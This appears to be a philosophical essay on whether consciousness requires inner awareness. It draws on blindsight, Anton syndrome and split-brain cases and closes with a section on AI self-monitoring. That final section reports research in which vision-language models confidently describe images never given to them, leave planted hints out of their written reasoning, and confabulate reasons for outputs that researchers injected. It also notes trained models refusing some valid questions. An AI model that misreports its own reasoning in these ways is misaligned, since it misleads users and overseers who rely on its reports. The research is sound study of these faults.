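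But the case fits rival theories equally well. On Lamme's view, GY has no experience because damage to the primary visual cortex has cut off the return signal, and his lack of inner awareness is a consequence. Others could say that he has no experience because the information does not reach the systems that control speech and spontaneous action. If GY's vision is unconscious, then representing something is not always enough for experiencing it, but it does not follow that inner awareness is what is missing.

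Phillips's reading is more threatening. If GY has a dim experience that he denies, the universal claim implies that he is aware of it while denying it. Giustina's idea that people are acquainted with each part of their experience through the whole suggests how this might happen. GY's dim experience would be like a leaf he sees as part of seeing a tree but has not attended to and could not describe.

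Giustina considers the objection that a brief glance at a tree may show its overall shape without its individual leaves. Experiments on this showed images for 40 to 400 milliseconds. She replies partly by taking the relevant moment to be long enough for full awareness. That is reasonable for ordinary experience, but many blindsight experiments use brief flashes. For these, she has to rely on her reading of Sperling's experiment. The analogy is limited, because Sperling's subjects said they had seen all the letters, whereas GY often says he has seen nothing.

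Inverse Anton syndrome makes the difficulty worse, because Hartmann's patient could name faces he denied seeing. Higher-order thought theorists can most easily accept this as unconscious vision, since they already hold that first-order states explain most of what people can do. But if he had a visual experience, all three theories imply that he was aware of it in some way that did not affect his judgement.

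### Can anything count against the universal claim?

When a patient denies having an experience, a defender of the universal claim can accept the denial or say that the patient misjudged their peripheral awareness. When a patient reports an experience that does not exist, the defender can attribute the report to mistaken judgement alone. These answers seem to cover every clinical finding so far, and nobody can check peripheral awareness directly. A critic can reasonably say that the claim remains unrefuted only because its defenders describe inner awareness in a way that no evidence can test.

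Defenders of the universal claim can correctly reply that their opponents have the same freedom. Someone who thinks experiences can occur without inner awareness can cite Hartmann's patient as an example, or accept that the patient had no experience if that turns out to be more plausible. The lack of a separate measure of inner awareness is a problem for both sides, but that is no reason to believe the universal claim.

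A better reply is that a fault in judgement has testable consequences. If a patient was peripherally aware of an experience but misclassified it, a better question or a change of attention should sometimes lead the patient to report it. This happened with P4, who had noticed sensations in his blind field before researchers asked the question that led him to report them, so the explanation in his case was more than a convenient excuse.

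The reply also suggests what would count against the universal claim. People can normally turn their attention to something they are peripherally aware of. Suppose a patient had normal attention, understood the questions and wanted to answer them, but could never find a particular experience despite strong evidence of having it. It would be hard to maintain that the patient had been peripherally aware of it. Hartmann's patient does not meet these conditions, because the damage may have affected his attention.

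It is hard to find strong evidence of an experience that the patient can never report. Eye movements and brain activity are useful signs because they accompany reported experiences in other people. In someone who denies an experience, the same signs might come from unconscious processing, as Kronemer and colleagues suggested for P5. So the claim is testable in principle, but testing it requires a measure of experience that researchers have good reason to trust when it conflicts with a sincere report, and they do not have one yet.

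Kriegel's own version of the claim has a further implication that seems hard to test through patients' reports. As Chaturvedi quotes it, he adds that inner awareness "is part of S's overall phenomenology", meaning that it contributes to what the experience is like. Losing it should then make an experience feel different. But a patient who had lost it would be poorly placed to notice the difference, and it is doubtful that they could remember it after recovering.

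Theories that explain consciousness by inner awareness are more open to refutation, because they also imply that the right kind of awareness is enough to make a state conscious. According to *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness are Empirically False*, studies of metacognition show that people can be aware of a mental state without its becoming conscious. If so, awareness does not always make a state conscious, but every conscious state might still involve awareness. Rosenthal could respond that the awareness in those studies did not meet his conditions, but if he always said this, critics could fairly accuse him of the same evasiveness.

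Mudrik (2025) describes a public debate in 2022 in which proponents of higher-order theories and of four other theories discussed what evidence could refute their views. Self-representationalism and the acquaintance theory were not among the five. Defenders of these two theories rely mainly on claims about what every experience is like, and they will probably have to say more about the brain before clinical evidence can count for or against either theory.

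### The verdict for each condition

Unnoticed deficits and split-brain confabulation do little to challenge any of the three theories. *Singularity and consciousness* (de Haan, Scholte and colleagues, 2021) criticizes supporters of three rival theories for treating anosognosia, neglect and split-brain cases as impairments of awareness without considering whether the patient is a single conscious subject. Inner-awareness theorists have to consider this too, as the case of P.S. showed. Link numbers in the table refer to the chain from stimulus (1) to explanation (7).

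| Condition | Reading | Broken link | Theories under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | Unconscious vision | Between first-order state (2) and experience (3) | None of the three, but rival theories fit equally well |
| Blindsight | Dim experience that the patient denies | Judgement (5) or report (6) | All three, unless the patient is peripherally aware of the experience |
| Anton syndrome | Mental images that the patient takes for sight | Judgement (5) | None |
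| Anton syndrome | No visual experience | Judgement (5), with no experience behind it | Rosenthal's theory, if the patient has a suitable thought about seeing |
| Inverse Anton syndrome | Unconscious vision | Between first-order state (2) and experience (3) | None |
| Inverse Anton syndrome | Experience with peripheral awareness | Judgement (5) | None directly, but the defence is hard to test |
| Inverse Anton syndrome | Experience without awareness | Inner awareness (4) | All three, because the universal claim is false |
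| Unnoticed loss of half the visual field | No experience on that side | First-order state (2); the patient also misjudges an ability, which lies outside the chain | None |
| Denial of paralysis | The patient feels the arm move | First-order state (2), which represents a movement that did not happen | None |
| Denial of paralysis | The patient thinks they feel movement but does not | Judgement (5) | Rosenthal's theory, if the thought is suitable |
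| Split-brain confabulation | Two subjects | Explanation (7) | None |
| Split-brain confabulation | One subject, who processed the snow scene unconsciously | Between first-order state (2) and experience (3), and explanation (7) | None |
| Split-brain confabulation | One subject, who experienced the snow scene without being aware of the experience | Inner awareness (4) and explanation (7) | All three, because the universal claim is false |

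## Whether first-person authority depends on constant self-awareness

The clinical cases challenge the presumption that people are right about their own minds more strongly than they challenge the universal claim, and some philosophers have used them to argue directly against that presumption.

Churchland's *Consciousness* (1983) begins with concepts that scientists relied on and later gave up, such as phlogiston, the ether and demonic possession. She argued that the concept of consciousness could change as drastically, and she used blindsight and denial of blindness against the idea that introspection gives certainty. A patient who denies being blind claims sight they lack, which counts against the infallibility of introspection. If Phillips is right, a blindsight patient who says no to a light may be overlooking an experience they have, which counts against its omniscience. People who see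 something can usually act on it and say that they see it, so one word covers all of this, but in these patients some of these abilities occur without the others.

Anton syndrome is a good reason to be careful with the word "see", but a weaker reason to expect the concept of consciousness to be abandoned as phlogiston was. Chemists found that phlogiston did not exist, whereas one can separate experience from judgement and report and still keep the concept of experience. Anton syndrome most clearly refutes the idea that people can be certain that they can see. That idea was never very plausible, because seeing depends on a working connection between a person's eyes, brain and surroundings, which introspection cannot guarantee. The more traditional claim is that people cannot be wrong about whether they are having a visual experience. Anton syndrome threatens this claim only if the patients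 have no such experience.

Metzinger, in *Precis of Being No One*, holds that conscious experience is a model of the world that the person having it cannot recognise as a model, a feature he calls transparency. He thinks that even in ordinary waking life, people do not realise how much of their experience they construct themselves. In *Being No One*, he uses Anton syndrome to argue that a person's sincere reports about their own consciousness can be dramatically wrong. The patients have all the concepts they need to judge their visual experience correctly but still misjudge it. He recalls a philosopher at a conference insisting to eminent neuropsychologists that the syndrome did not exist because it was impossible.

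Nobody can rule out a clinical condition by analysing a concept, so Metzinger was right to object. But he assumes that the patients' visual world has vanished, and on the imagery reading it has not. Transparency, the failure to notice that one's experience is a construction, is also a different kind of error from the one Anton patients may be making. A person could make this error and still know what their experience is like, just as someone absorbed in a film may forget the projector and still describe the film accurately.

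### Shoemaker's argument

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1975 that if people could make a certain kind of mistake about experience, nobody would know their own mind. Macpherson reconstructs his argument to answer it. Suppose that injury causes pain, and that pain makes people cry out, pull away, judge that they are in pain and say so. An "ersatz" pain would have the same causes and effects but would not feel like anything. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that functions exactly like a human being but has ersatz states instead of experiences.

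1. If zombies are possible, ersatz states are possible.
2. If ersatz states are possible, we do not know whether we have any experiences.
3. We do know that we have experiences.
4. So ersatz states are not possible (from 2 and 3).
5. So zombies are not possible (from 1 and 4).

Premise 2 is the controversial one. A zombie with an ersatz pain would judge that it was in pain as confidently as an injured person does. If that judgement can occur without pain, making it does not show that one is in pain. Someone who asks how they know they are not a zombie may find that this judgement is their only evidence.

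Macpherson thinks the conclusion is wrong, partly because zombies seem conceivable and partly because of Anton syndrome. H.S. did not have an ersatz visual experience, since whatever state she was in did not function as seeing does. She mistook a comb for an exercise book, for example. But on the no-experience reading, she seems to have wrongly judged that she was having a visual experience. Ersatz states are worrying for the same reason, because if this error happened to her, anyone can ask how they know it is not happening to them.

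Many philosophers would reply that the possibility of error does not destroy knowledge. Some say that a person who believes there is a table in front of them knows it if they would not have been wrong in any similar situation. Others say it is enough if their way of forming beliefs is reliable. Macpherson finds such answers unsatisfying because they show only that we have knowledge if certain conditions hold, and nobody can tell by reflection whether they do. She thinks people know unconditionally that they have experiences. Even if everyone else on Earth were a zombie, so that most judgements of this kind were false, she thinks the one conscious person would know that they were conscious.

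She acknowledges that some will find this intuition controversial. Anyone who does not share it can give Shoemaker a simpler answer. Healthy people judge reliably whether they are having a visual experience, and H.S.'s mistake tells us little about them because she had extensive brain damage. This answer makes self-knowledge depend partly on facts about the brain that people cannot discover by introspection.

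### Macpherson's disjunctive theory

Macpherson adapts her answer from disjunctivism about perception. On a common version of that theory, seeing a table and hallucinating one are different kinds of mental state, even if the person cannot tell them apart. The table is part of the first state, but no such object is part of the second. Macpherson does not accept this theory of perception, but she accepts a similar one about introspection.

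In what she calls the good case, a person has an experience and judges that they have it. What the experience is like is literally part of the judgement, so the judgement could not exist without the experience. In the bad case, the person lacks the experience but is in a state they cannot tell apart from such a judgement, which she calls a pseudo-judgement. On her view, H.S. did not falsely judge that she was having a visual experience, because she could not make that judgement without the experience.

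H.S. made her claim so firmly that it is odd to deny she judged it true. Macpherson replies that H.S. could still entertain the thought that she was having a visual experience, since she remembered what seeing was like. Entertaining a thought and judging it true can have different requirements. For example, many philosophers think a person can suppose an outright contradiction but cannot consciously believe it.

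She also offers a milder version, in which pseudo-judgements are a radically different kind of judgement, and she suspects that little depends on which version we choose. This concession makes the theory less striking than it first appears, because H.S. does judge falsely in the milder version. The claim that nobody can wrongly judge that they are having an experience therefore depends partly on how one uses the word "judge". Both versions still imply that a healthy person's judgement contains the experience it is about and that H.S.'s did not.

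Macpherson can then say that Shoemaker was half right. A zombie's injuries could put it into an inner state that makes it say "I'm in pain", because that state could be a pseudo-judgement. But they could not make it judge that it was in pain, since it would have no pain to form part of the judgement. Only a zombie that could make that judgement would threaten our knowledge of our own experiences.

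### Can the subject tell which case they are in?

According to Macpherson, a person in the bad case cannot tell by reflection that they are in it, but a person in the good case can tell that they are. This is possible because being in a condition can affect a person's ability to identify it. It is an exception to our usual expectation that if we can tell one thing from another, we can also tell the second from the first. A sober person can often know that they are sober, while someone who is drunk may be unable to tell. Macpherson takes a similar example from Bernard Williams, who held that a person who is awake can sometimes know it, while a person who is dreaming may be unable to tell whether they are awake.

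These examples show that the asymmetry is possible, but they are less helpful in explaining how the person in the good case knows. A sober person can remember what they drank and check whether they can walk in a straight line. Macpherson's theory does not allow a sighted person any such evidence, since they are supposed to know by reflection alone, relying on the experience itself. If asked, H.S. would also have said that she was relying on her experience. So the theory explains how the sighted person could know, but they could say nothing to support their claim that H.S. could not say too. Macpherson can reasonably answer that people can know things without being able to convince a sceptic.

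This is a serious limitation for first-person authority, however, because authority is a presumption that listeners make. A doctor may hear "I see scissors" in the same tone of voice from a sighted patient and from H.S. Even if only one of them has made a genuine judgement, the doctor has to find out which, perhaps by hiding the scissors. Similarly, a police officer can accept that sober drivers know they are sober and still want them to take a breath test.

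The theory also covers only some judgements. Macpherson's main claim is about judging *that* one has an experience, and she leaves open whether to extend it to judging what kind of experience it is, such as an experience of red. She says that her theory does not guarantee that people will recognise their experiences or refrain from denying them. It therefore does not support GY's claim that he sees nothing.

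If the imagery reading is correct, H.S. was having a visual experience and was in the good case. The theory could still answer Shoemaker, but no known patient would illustrate the bad case.

### Attending to an experience and classifying it

Giustina and Kriegel explain mistakes without denying that the patient makes a judgement. They start from Dretske's distinction between seeing a green tree and seeing *that* the tree is green. A cat without the concept of toast can smell burning toast, but it cannot smell that the toast is burning. They argue that introspection divides in the same way into thing-introspection, such as attending to one's hunger, and fact-introspection, such as noticing that one is hungry.

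Attending to an experience differs logically from noticing a fact about it. If someone attends to their hunger, and the hunger is mild, they are attending to a mild hunger. But they can notice that they are hungry without noticing that they are *mildly* hungry. Fact-introspection also needs concepts, whereas a person tasting an oyster for the first time can attend to the taste without having any concept for it. A person can put into words only what they have classified, even if just as "a strange taste".

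Giustina and Kriegel describe the path from experience to belief in four stages.

1. The person is peripherally aware of the experience.
2. They turn their attention to it (thing-introspection).
3. They classify it, for example as hunger (fact-introspection).
4. They accept the classification and so believe that they are hungry.

They think the first two stages cannot go wrong if, as one version of self-representationalism holds, an experience feels the way it represents itself as feeling. This infallibility is fairly trivial, because the representation makes the experience feel that way. Similarly, parents who name their daughter Ruth cannot be wrong about what they have named her, because naming her makes it her name. Mistakes arise when people classify an experience or accept a classification they should have doubted.

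Any infallibility at the first two stages may not extend to what a person says, because a statement expresses a belief formed at the end of this path, after the experience has been classified. Giustina and Kriegel call the classifying a modest step and would be surprised if it were unreliable, but they acknowledge that they have not shown it to be reliable. The clinical cases are evidence about this step. For example, GR's answers on the two scales suggest that for faint experiences the classification depends heavily on which categories the experimenter supplies.

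Giustina and Kriegel also contrast introspection with perception. Someone who wrongly thinks they see a butterfly may have misidentified a moth, or may be hallucinating when nothing is there. As far as Giustina and Kriegel can tell, every introspective mistake misidentifies an experience the person does have, so the no-experience reading of H.S. is awkward for them.

### Judgements that use the experience itself

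Gertler (2012), in *Renewed Acquaintance*, defends a small class of judgements that do reach the stage of belief. She asks the reader to pinch themselves, attend to the feeling, and judge that *this* quality is present in them now. The word "this" picks out the quality by means of the feeling itself, so the feeling is part of what the person judges. Gertler claims that some introspective knowledge consists in judgements that meet three conditions:

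- They have a direct tie, and not only a causal one, to what makes them true.
- Their justification depends only on the person's conscious states at the time.
- They have stronger justification than any judgement about the world, or about oneself, that rests on experience but fails the other two conditions.

Someone with good reason to suspect that they have taken a hallucinogen has less reason to believe that there is a table in the room. The suspicion does not undermine their judgement that they feel a pinch, because they would still be feeling it even if a drug or a mad scientist had caused it.

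Gertler claims only that some judgements are like this. In a well-known example, someone looks at a hen with 48 visible speckles and cannot say whether their experience is of 48 or 47. In another, fraternity members blindfold a recruit and tell him they are about to cut his throat with a razor. They touch his throat with an icicle, and he cries out, apparently believing he is in pain. Gertler distinguishes how an experience feels from how the person is inclined to describe it, and the recruit's expectation affected his description. As a remedy, she proposes that people give up every belief about an experience that depends on anything except how it feels, until what they are inclined to believe matches the feeling.

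H.S. resembles the recruit, since she described what she had reason to expect. Gertler's advice might have helped her a little, since she was willing to admit to some guessing. With more caution, she might have said only "I am having this visual feeling" instead of "I see scissors". If she had a mental image, that would have been true. If she had no visual experience, "this" would have referred to nothing, or to some feeling that was not visual, and caution would not have revealed the mistake. Gertler suggests that readers test the method on themselves and reports that she finds it nearly impossible to doubt the result, but H.S. might well have reported the same.

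### Sorting what people say about themselves

The cases therefore bear very differently on different statements. The table arranges five of them, roughly from the most secure to the least.

| Statement | What makes it true | Clinical evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel this now" | A present experience that the speaker is attending to | None, unless H.S. had no experience for "this" to pick out |
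| "I see scissors" | A present experience of a particular kind, and, if the speaker means real sight, actual scissors | H.S., who was wrong about seeing and possibly about having the experience |
| "I see nothing" | The absence of any visual experience | P4 at first, GR's two sets of answers, and GY if Phillips is right |
| "My sight is normal" | An ability that matches other people's, or the speaker's own in the past | Anton syndrome, hemianopia, glaucoma and macular degeneration |
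| "I did it because I saw a chicken" | The cause of an action | P.S. when he explained the shovel |

"I feel this now" is secure partly because it contains so little information. A listener learns that the speaker is feeling something, but not what. Robert Stalnaker has objected that if an experience were part of the judgement about it, people could not communicate what they know about their experiences. Gertler argues that her view does not have this consequence. But a patient who wants a doctor's help must add that the feeling is burning, or that it is in the left arm, and each addition can be wrong.

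"I see nothing" has a different basis from "I see something". In Gertler's method, a person uses an experience to make a judgement about it, but someone who is right to say that they see nothing has no visual experience to use. They are like someone who looks in a cupboard and says there is no sugar. How far to trust their report depends on how thoroughly they looked and what they would have counted as sugar. P4, for example, at first did not count his sensations as seeing.

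The last two statements are about an ability and a cause, not present experience, so even perfect awareness of one's present experience would not guarantee that either is true. Carruthers would also count statements about decisions and intentions as doubtful.

### How often "my sight is normal" is true

A calculation shows that the credibility of some of these statements has little to do with inner awareness. Suppose a doctor talks to 100 people with hemianopia and 100 healthy people, without knowing who is who. As in the study that tested patients within a day of a stroke, 62 of the 100 patients are unaware of their loss. Everyone makes one of two statements, and all the healthy people say that their sight is normal.

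| | "My sight is normal" | "I have lost half my sight" |
|---|---|---|
| People with hemianopia | 62 | 38 |
| Healthy people | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 162 | 38 |
| Share of statements that are true | 100 of 162 (62%) | 38 of 38 (100%) |

Before anyone speaks, the doctor should give each person a 50 per cent chance of being healthy. Hearing "my sight is normal" raises that chance only to 62 per cent. If 19 per cent of the patients were unaware, the lowest rate in the studies that Michel and colleagues list, the chance would rise to 84 per cent. At the highest rate, 88 per cent, it would rise only to 53 per cent, so the statement would be almost no evidence of health.

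In this example, the statement "I have lost half my sight" is always true, but only because the example assumes that no healthy person says it. If two healthy people said it by mistake, it would be true 38 times in 40. The difference between this statement and a report of normal sight fits the idea of Michel and colleagues that no news is good news. "Normal" may mean only that the speaker knows of nothing wrong, whereas a person who reports a loss has usually found some evidence of it.

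Suppose the doctor instead talks to 100,000 people in the street, 100 of whom have hemianopia (an invented rate). If 62 of the 100 are unaware of it, 99,962 people say that their sight is normal, and 99,900 of them (99.94 per cent) are right. These people are no better at noticing a loss than those in the first example, and their statement is more trustworthy only because fewer of them have one. A doctor who told all 100,000 people that their sight was normal, without asking them anything, would be right 99.90 per cent of the time.

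So listeners are right to believe most people who say their sight is normal, but the speakers' awareness of their own experience is only a very small part of the reason. It matters more when someone reports a present experience, for example by looking straight ahead, holding up their left hand at the edge of their view and saying "I am seeing my left hand now". On Macpherson's theory, nobody could genuinely judge this without having a visual experience, though her main claim does not guarantee that the experience is of a hand. An unaware patient who tries the same test might notice that something is missing, much as many patients accept their deficit after perimetry.

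### Learning about oneself by inference

The 38 patients who reported their loss did not need inner awareness of it. If they have no experience on the blind side, they have none there to be aware of, and they may have worked out the loss from evidence such as a failed test. Their reports about themselves are true and, in the example, more reliable than those of the other 162 people.

But people can be reliable about themselves without having first-person authority. A patient who has learned of a blind area from a perimetry chart has the same evidence as the doctor, who probably reads the chart better. If they disagree about where the blind area ends, we have no special reason to believe the patient. GY is in a similar position when he says he can locate lights on his blind side, if he knows this only because experimenters have told him his scores. People who learn about themselves in this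 way deserve the same trust as any honest, well-informed witness.

Authority about experience need not depend on constant inner awareness. Suppose that the universal claim is false, and that the person watching the news is not aware of tasting the mango until someone asks about it. They then attend to the taste and say that it is sweet. Their answer would be as trustworthy as if they had been peripherally aware of the taste all along, because Gertler's conditions concern only their conscious states at the time of the judgement. She says that such judgements are neutral about whether the experience began before the person attended to it. Only a statement about what the mango tasted like a minute ago would be less trustworthy.

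The argument for first-person authority can therefore replace the universal claim with a weaker one, that people can usually attend to their experiences when they have reason to. A defender of constant inner awareness might object that people can only turn their attention to something they are already aware of. Giustina and Kriegel say, for example, that a reader is already inattentively aware of the soles of their shoes. That may be true, but a question about the reader's feet could also direct attention to a feeling the reader had not been aware of. Both accounts predict that the reader will answer correctly, so people's usual accuracy about such things is poor evidence for constant inner awareness.

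First-person authority depends much more on being able to access an experience on demand than on constant self-awareness. If Hartmann's patient did have visual experiences when he named faces, he could not access them even when his doctors confronted him with his correct answers. His denial that he saw anything would have been false, and he would have had no better way than his doctors of discovering this. Like them, he could have learned from his scores that he was able to recognise faces.

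## Monitoring faults in artificial systems

Hartmann's patient could learn from his scores only because his doctors kept them. Engineers are in a similar position when an artificial system reports on itself, as when a program attaches a confidence rating to its answer or a chatbot explains how it reached a conclusion. Such a system may have a monitoring fault, in which the part that does the task works but the part that tracks or reports the system's own states does not.

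Comparing such systems with patients does not assume that machines have experiences. If they have none, links 3 and 4 of the chain are absent, leaving the input, the internal state that represents it, a judgement about that state, the report and the explanation. A "judgement" here can be just an internal signal, such as a confidence score.

### A working task with a disconnected monitor

In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) used small metacognitive neural networks to study what wagers like GY's measure. In these, a second-order network learns to judge the performance of a first-order network that does the task. The second-order network plays no part in producing the answers, so damage to it should impair the wagers but not the answers.

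Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, made this kind of lesion in 20 trained agents in a simple grid world. Each agent saw a faint cue and moved to one of two places to indicate the cue's type. On half the trials it also gave a confidence value between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won a point if the answer was right and lost one if wrong. A lower value meant opting out for no points.

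The agents held task information in a small shared memory, the workspace. A separate component, the self-model, summarised the workspace and the agent's planned action. The confidence value depended only on that summary, which the agent did not use to choose its action.

When Phua replaced the self-model's output with zeros, accuracy fell only from 88.5 to 88.2 per cent, but confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one dropped from 92 per cent to 50 per cent, which is chance level.

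The confidence value stuck at about 0.54 instead of dropping to zero. That counts as a bet under Phua's rules, so a lesioned agent would bet on nearly every trial. At 88.2 per cent correct, it would earn about 0.76 points per bet, while an agent that opted out of every wrong answer would average 0.88 points per trial. The fault would not show up in accuracy and would reduce the winnings only slightly.

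Phua calls this a synthetic analogue of blindsight and states that the agents are not conscious. The result was close to guaranteed, because Phua gave the confidence value a single source and then removed it. It shows that a system can be built this way, which leaves open whether GY's brain works the same way. GY also denies seeing things, which the lesioned agent does not do.

In a more informative control experiment, Phua left the self-model intact and disabled the workspace it monitors. Confidence again became useless, but the agents did not become overconfident. They opted out on about 14 per cent of trials, compared with 4 per cent when the workspace was working. So a monitor that loses its input does not automatically produce high confidence. If patients with Anton syndrome are confident, their confidence must come from something else, such as mental images or strong expectations.

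### Describing images that were never there

Expectation seems to supply the content in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked such models 200 questions about images without providing the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025, described details of the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time on average, with no sign of doubt. When the researchers added instructions commonly used in evaluations, most of the models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

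Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a model's description of an image that does not exist. The models they tested invented car number plates, expiry dates and nodules in the brain. When repeatedly asked to diagnose nonexistent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro often answered with urgent conditions such as a severe heart attack or melanoma.

Many mirages led to correct answers. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy without any images, so the questions evidently contain clues to the answers. To see how well a model could do from such clues alone, the researchers trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat the leading vision-language models, and radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

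Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found mirage rates between 57.3 and 75.0 per cent in 14 models, using 19,004 samples that included unrelated and blank images, so the behaviour is not limited to a few models or one set of questions. A model may also ignore an image it receives. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the answer alone would not reveal this, and compares each answer with the one the model gave without the image.

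The comparison with Anton syndrome is an inference, though a fairly close one, because Asadi and colleagues explain the effect by how the models are trained. H.S. heard scissors and described what scissors usually look like, much as the models describe what X-rays often show after reading a question about one. But the models have no equivalent of H.S.'s strokes, since they can process an image when they get one.

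When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Asadi and colleagues infer that guessing and mirages involve different modes of operation, but acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. The drop is only weak evidence for separate modes, since a change of instruction can alter a model's answers for many reasons. Still, the instruction changed how the model answered, whereas H.S. went on insisting that she saw an exercise book after her doctor suggested there might be none.

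### Faults that raise no alarm

Asadi and colleagues warn that the same thing will happen if an image fails to upload or software drops it before it reaches the model. The user gets a fluent answer and no error message.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces this failure to report a missing or mismatched image to training data that contain no such cases. The model never learns what to do without the right image, so it answers as if it had worked out the image from the question. This resembles a comparator that lacks a suitable expectation, although a patient with hemianopia has lost a capacity that the model never had.

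The researchers then trained ten models to decline when the evidence was missing. The rate of unfounded answers fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent, and the models stopped describing blank images. Most of the remaining errors involved real images of the right kind that didn't belong to the question, such as, presumably, another patient's scan. The trained models also refused some questions that came with the correct image, so some of the improvement may reflect a stricter criterion for answering rather than better detection of bad evidence.

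In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) notes that language models can also misjudge what they know, sometimes claiming knowledge they lack and sometimes denying knowledge they have. But Lindsey cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models assigned fairly accurate probabilities to their answers when the options appeared in the right format. Other researchers have taught models to refuse questions they would get wrong.

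Lindsey and his colleagues have also examined how a model distinguishes familiar people and things from unfamiliar ones. The mechanism for this appeared to be separate from the one that retrieves facts. If so, a fault in the first mechanism could make a model answer confidently about a person it has no information on, or refuse to answer about a famous one, even though its stored facts were unchanged. The cognitive awareness model of anosognosia allows for a similar error in people because it includes a separate "personal database", but no one has shown that the two arrangements work alike.

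### Explanations that do not describe the process

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a model asked how it had added two numbers described the school method of adding the units, carrying any ten and adding the tens. The model's internal computation worked differently. Lindsey cites this research as an example of models failing to describe how they calculate.

The mismatch can arise because a model can learn to add from examples of correct sums and learn to explain addition from textbooks, and nothing guarantees that the two will agree. P.S. also drew on general knowledge to explain why he chose a shovel, because surgery had cut the connection between the real cause and his speech. The model may never have had such a connection.

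The same question arises about the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. In other tests, the correct option came first in every worked example, and the models began to favour the first option. Leaving out an influence is a milder fault than inventing one, but either would mislead a reader who took the reasoning as a complete account. In mirages, according to Asadi and colleagues, models that answer from textual clues often do not mention the clues and instead describe an image that would justify the answer.

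Lindsey comes closest to reproducing the conditions of the split-brain experiments because he supplied the cause of the model's behavior himself, using a technique called concept injection. A language model represents a concept, such as bread, as a pattern of numbers in its internal layers. Researchers can estimate this pattern by recording the model's activity on a prompt about bread and subtracting its average activity on other prompts. They can then add the pattern to the model's activity while it processes something else.

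Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually answered that it was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread while the model was processing the sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. In one example it called its own reason bizarre and withdrew it. In another it confidently gave a plausible reason.

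Lindsey calls these reasons confabulated. The parallel with P.S. is an inference, and an imperfect one. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, and injecting the right one after the replaced word had no effect. So the model made up its reason, but its answer that it had meant to say "bread" depended on its earlier internal state, which the experimenter had tampered with.

### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

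A model could report accurately on itself without any special access, by reading its own output as an outsider would. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models have such access. They trained a model to predict facts about its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character of an answer, and trained a second model to predict the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second model did, which suggests that it had information its behaviour did not reveal.

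The models' advantage disappeared for some properties, usually those of long answers. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers, so they lacked special access to influences that models tend to leave out of their written reasoning.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, saw a flaw in this design. A model may predict itself better than another model can simply because it resembles itself more closely. Similarly, someone's identical twin might predict their choices better than a stranger could, without looking into their mind.

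Song and her colleagues measured each model in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigns to two sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The second measure, ΔMeta, compares the probabilities of the model's possible answers when it is asked which sentence is better, or whether each is acceptable. If model A has privileged access, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than the ΔDirect of a nearly identical model B.

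They tested 21 open models, including pairs that differed only in the random seed used for training. Across 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed enough to be useful, the correlation between models' answers and their probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to the other models. A next-word prediction experiment with four sets of 1,000 items gave the same result.

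One might object that whether a sentence is grammatical differs from how likely one is to produce it. The word-prediction experiment partly addresses this objection because it tests more directly what the model would do. Song and her colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models, whose probabilities they could not inspect, might do better.

Part of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, which requires a self-report to give insight into the model's workings based on its internal activity at the time. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues also require the process that produces the self-report to be more reliable than any available to an outsider using the same amount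 of computation or less.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, illustrates the difference. A model can guess its temperature by noticing how erratic its text is. But models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that anyone with the text can use the same cues. A model that infers its temperature this way has no more authority about it than a patient has about a blind area known only from a perimetry chart.

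### Noticing a planted concept

Lindsey's main experiment tested whether models could make a report that an outsider could not make so easily. He told models that he might inject a "thought" into their processing and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

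Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey chose the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard versions of the Claude models he tested never reported one. When he injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, the models did not say yes more often, so the injections had not simply made them agreeable.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, and the influence must not pass through the model's own written output. The model must also represent the state as its own, instead of only expressing the state's content. Lindsey notes that such a representation is sometimes called a higher-order thought, so the link to Rosenthal's theory here is his own. He has only indirect evidence that models meet the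 fourth condition, and he does not address whether they have experiences.

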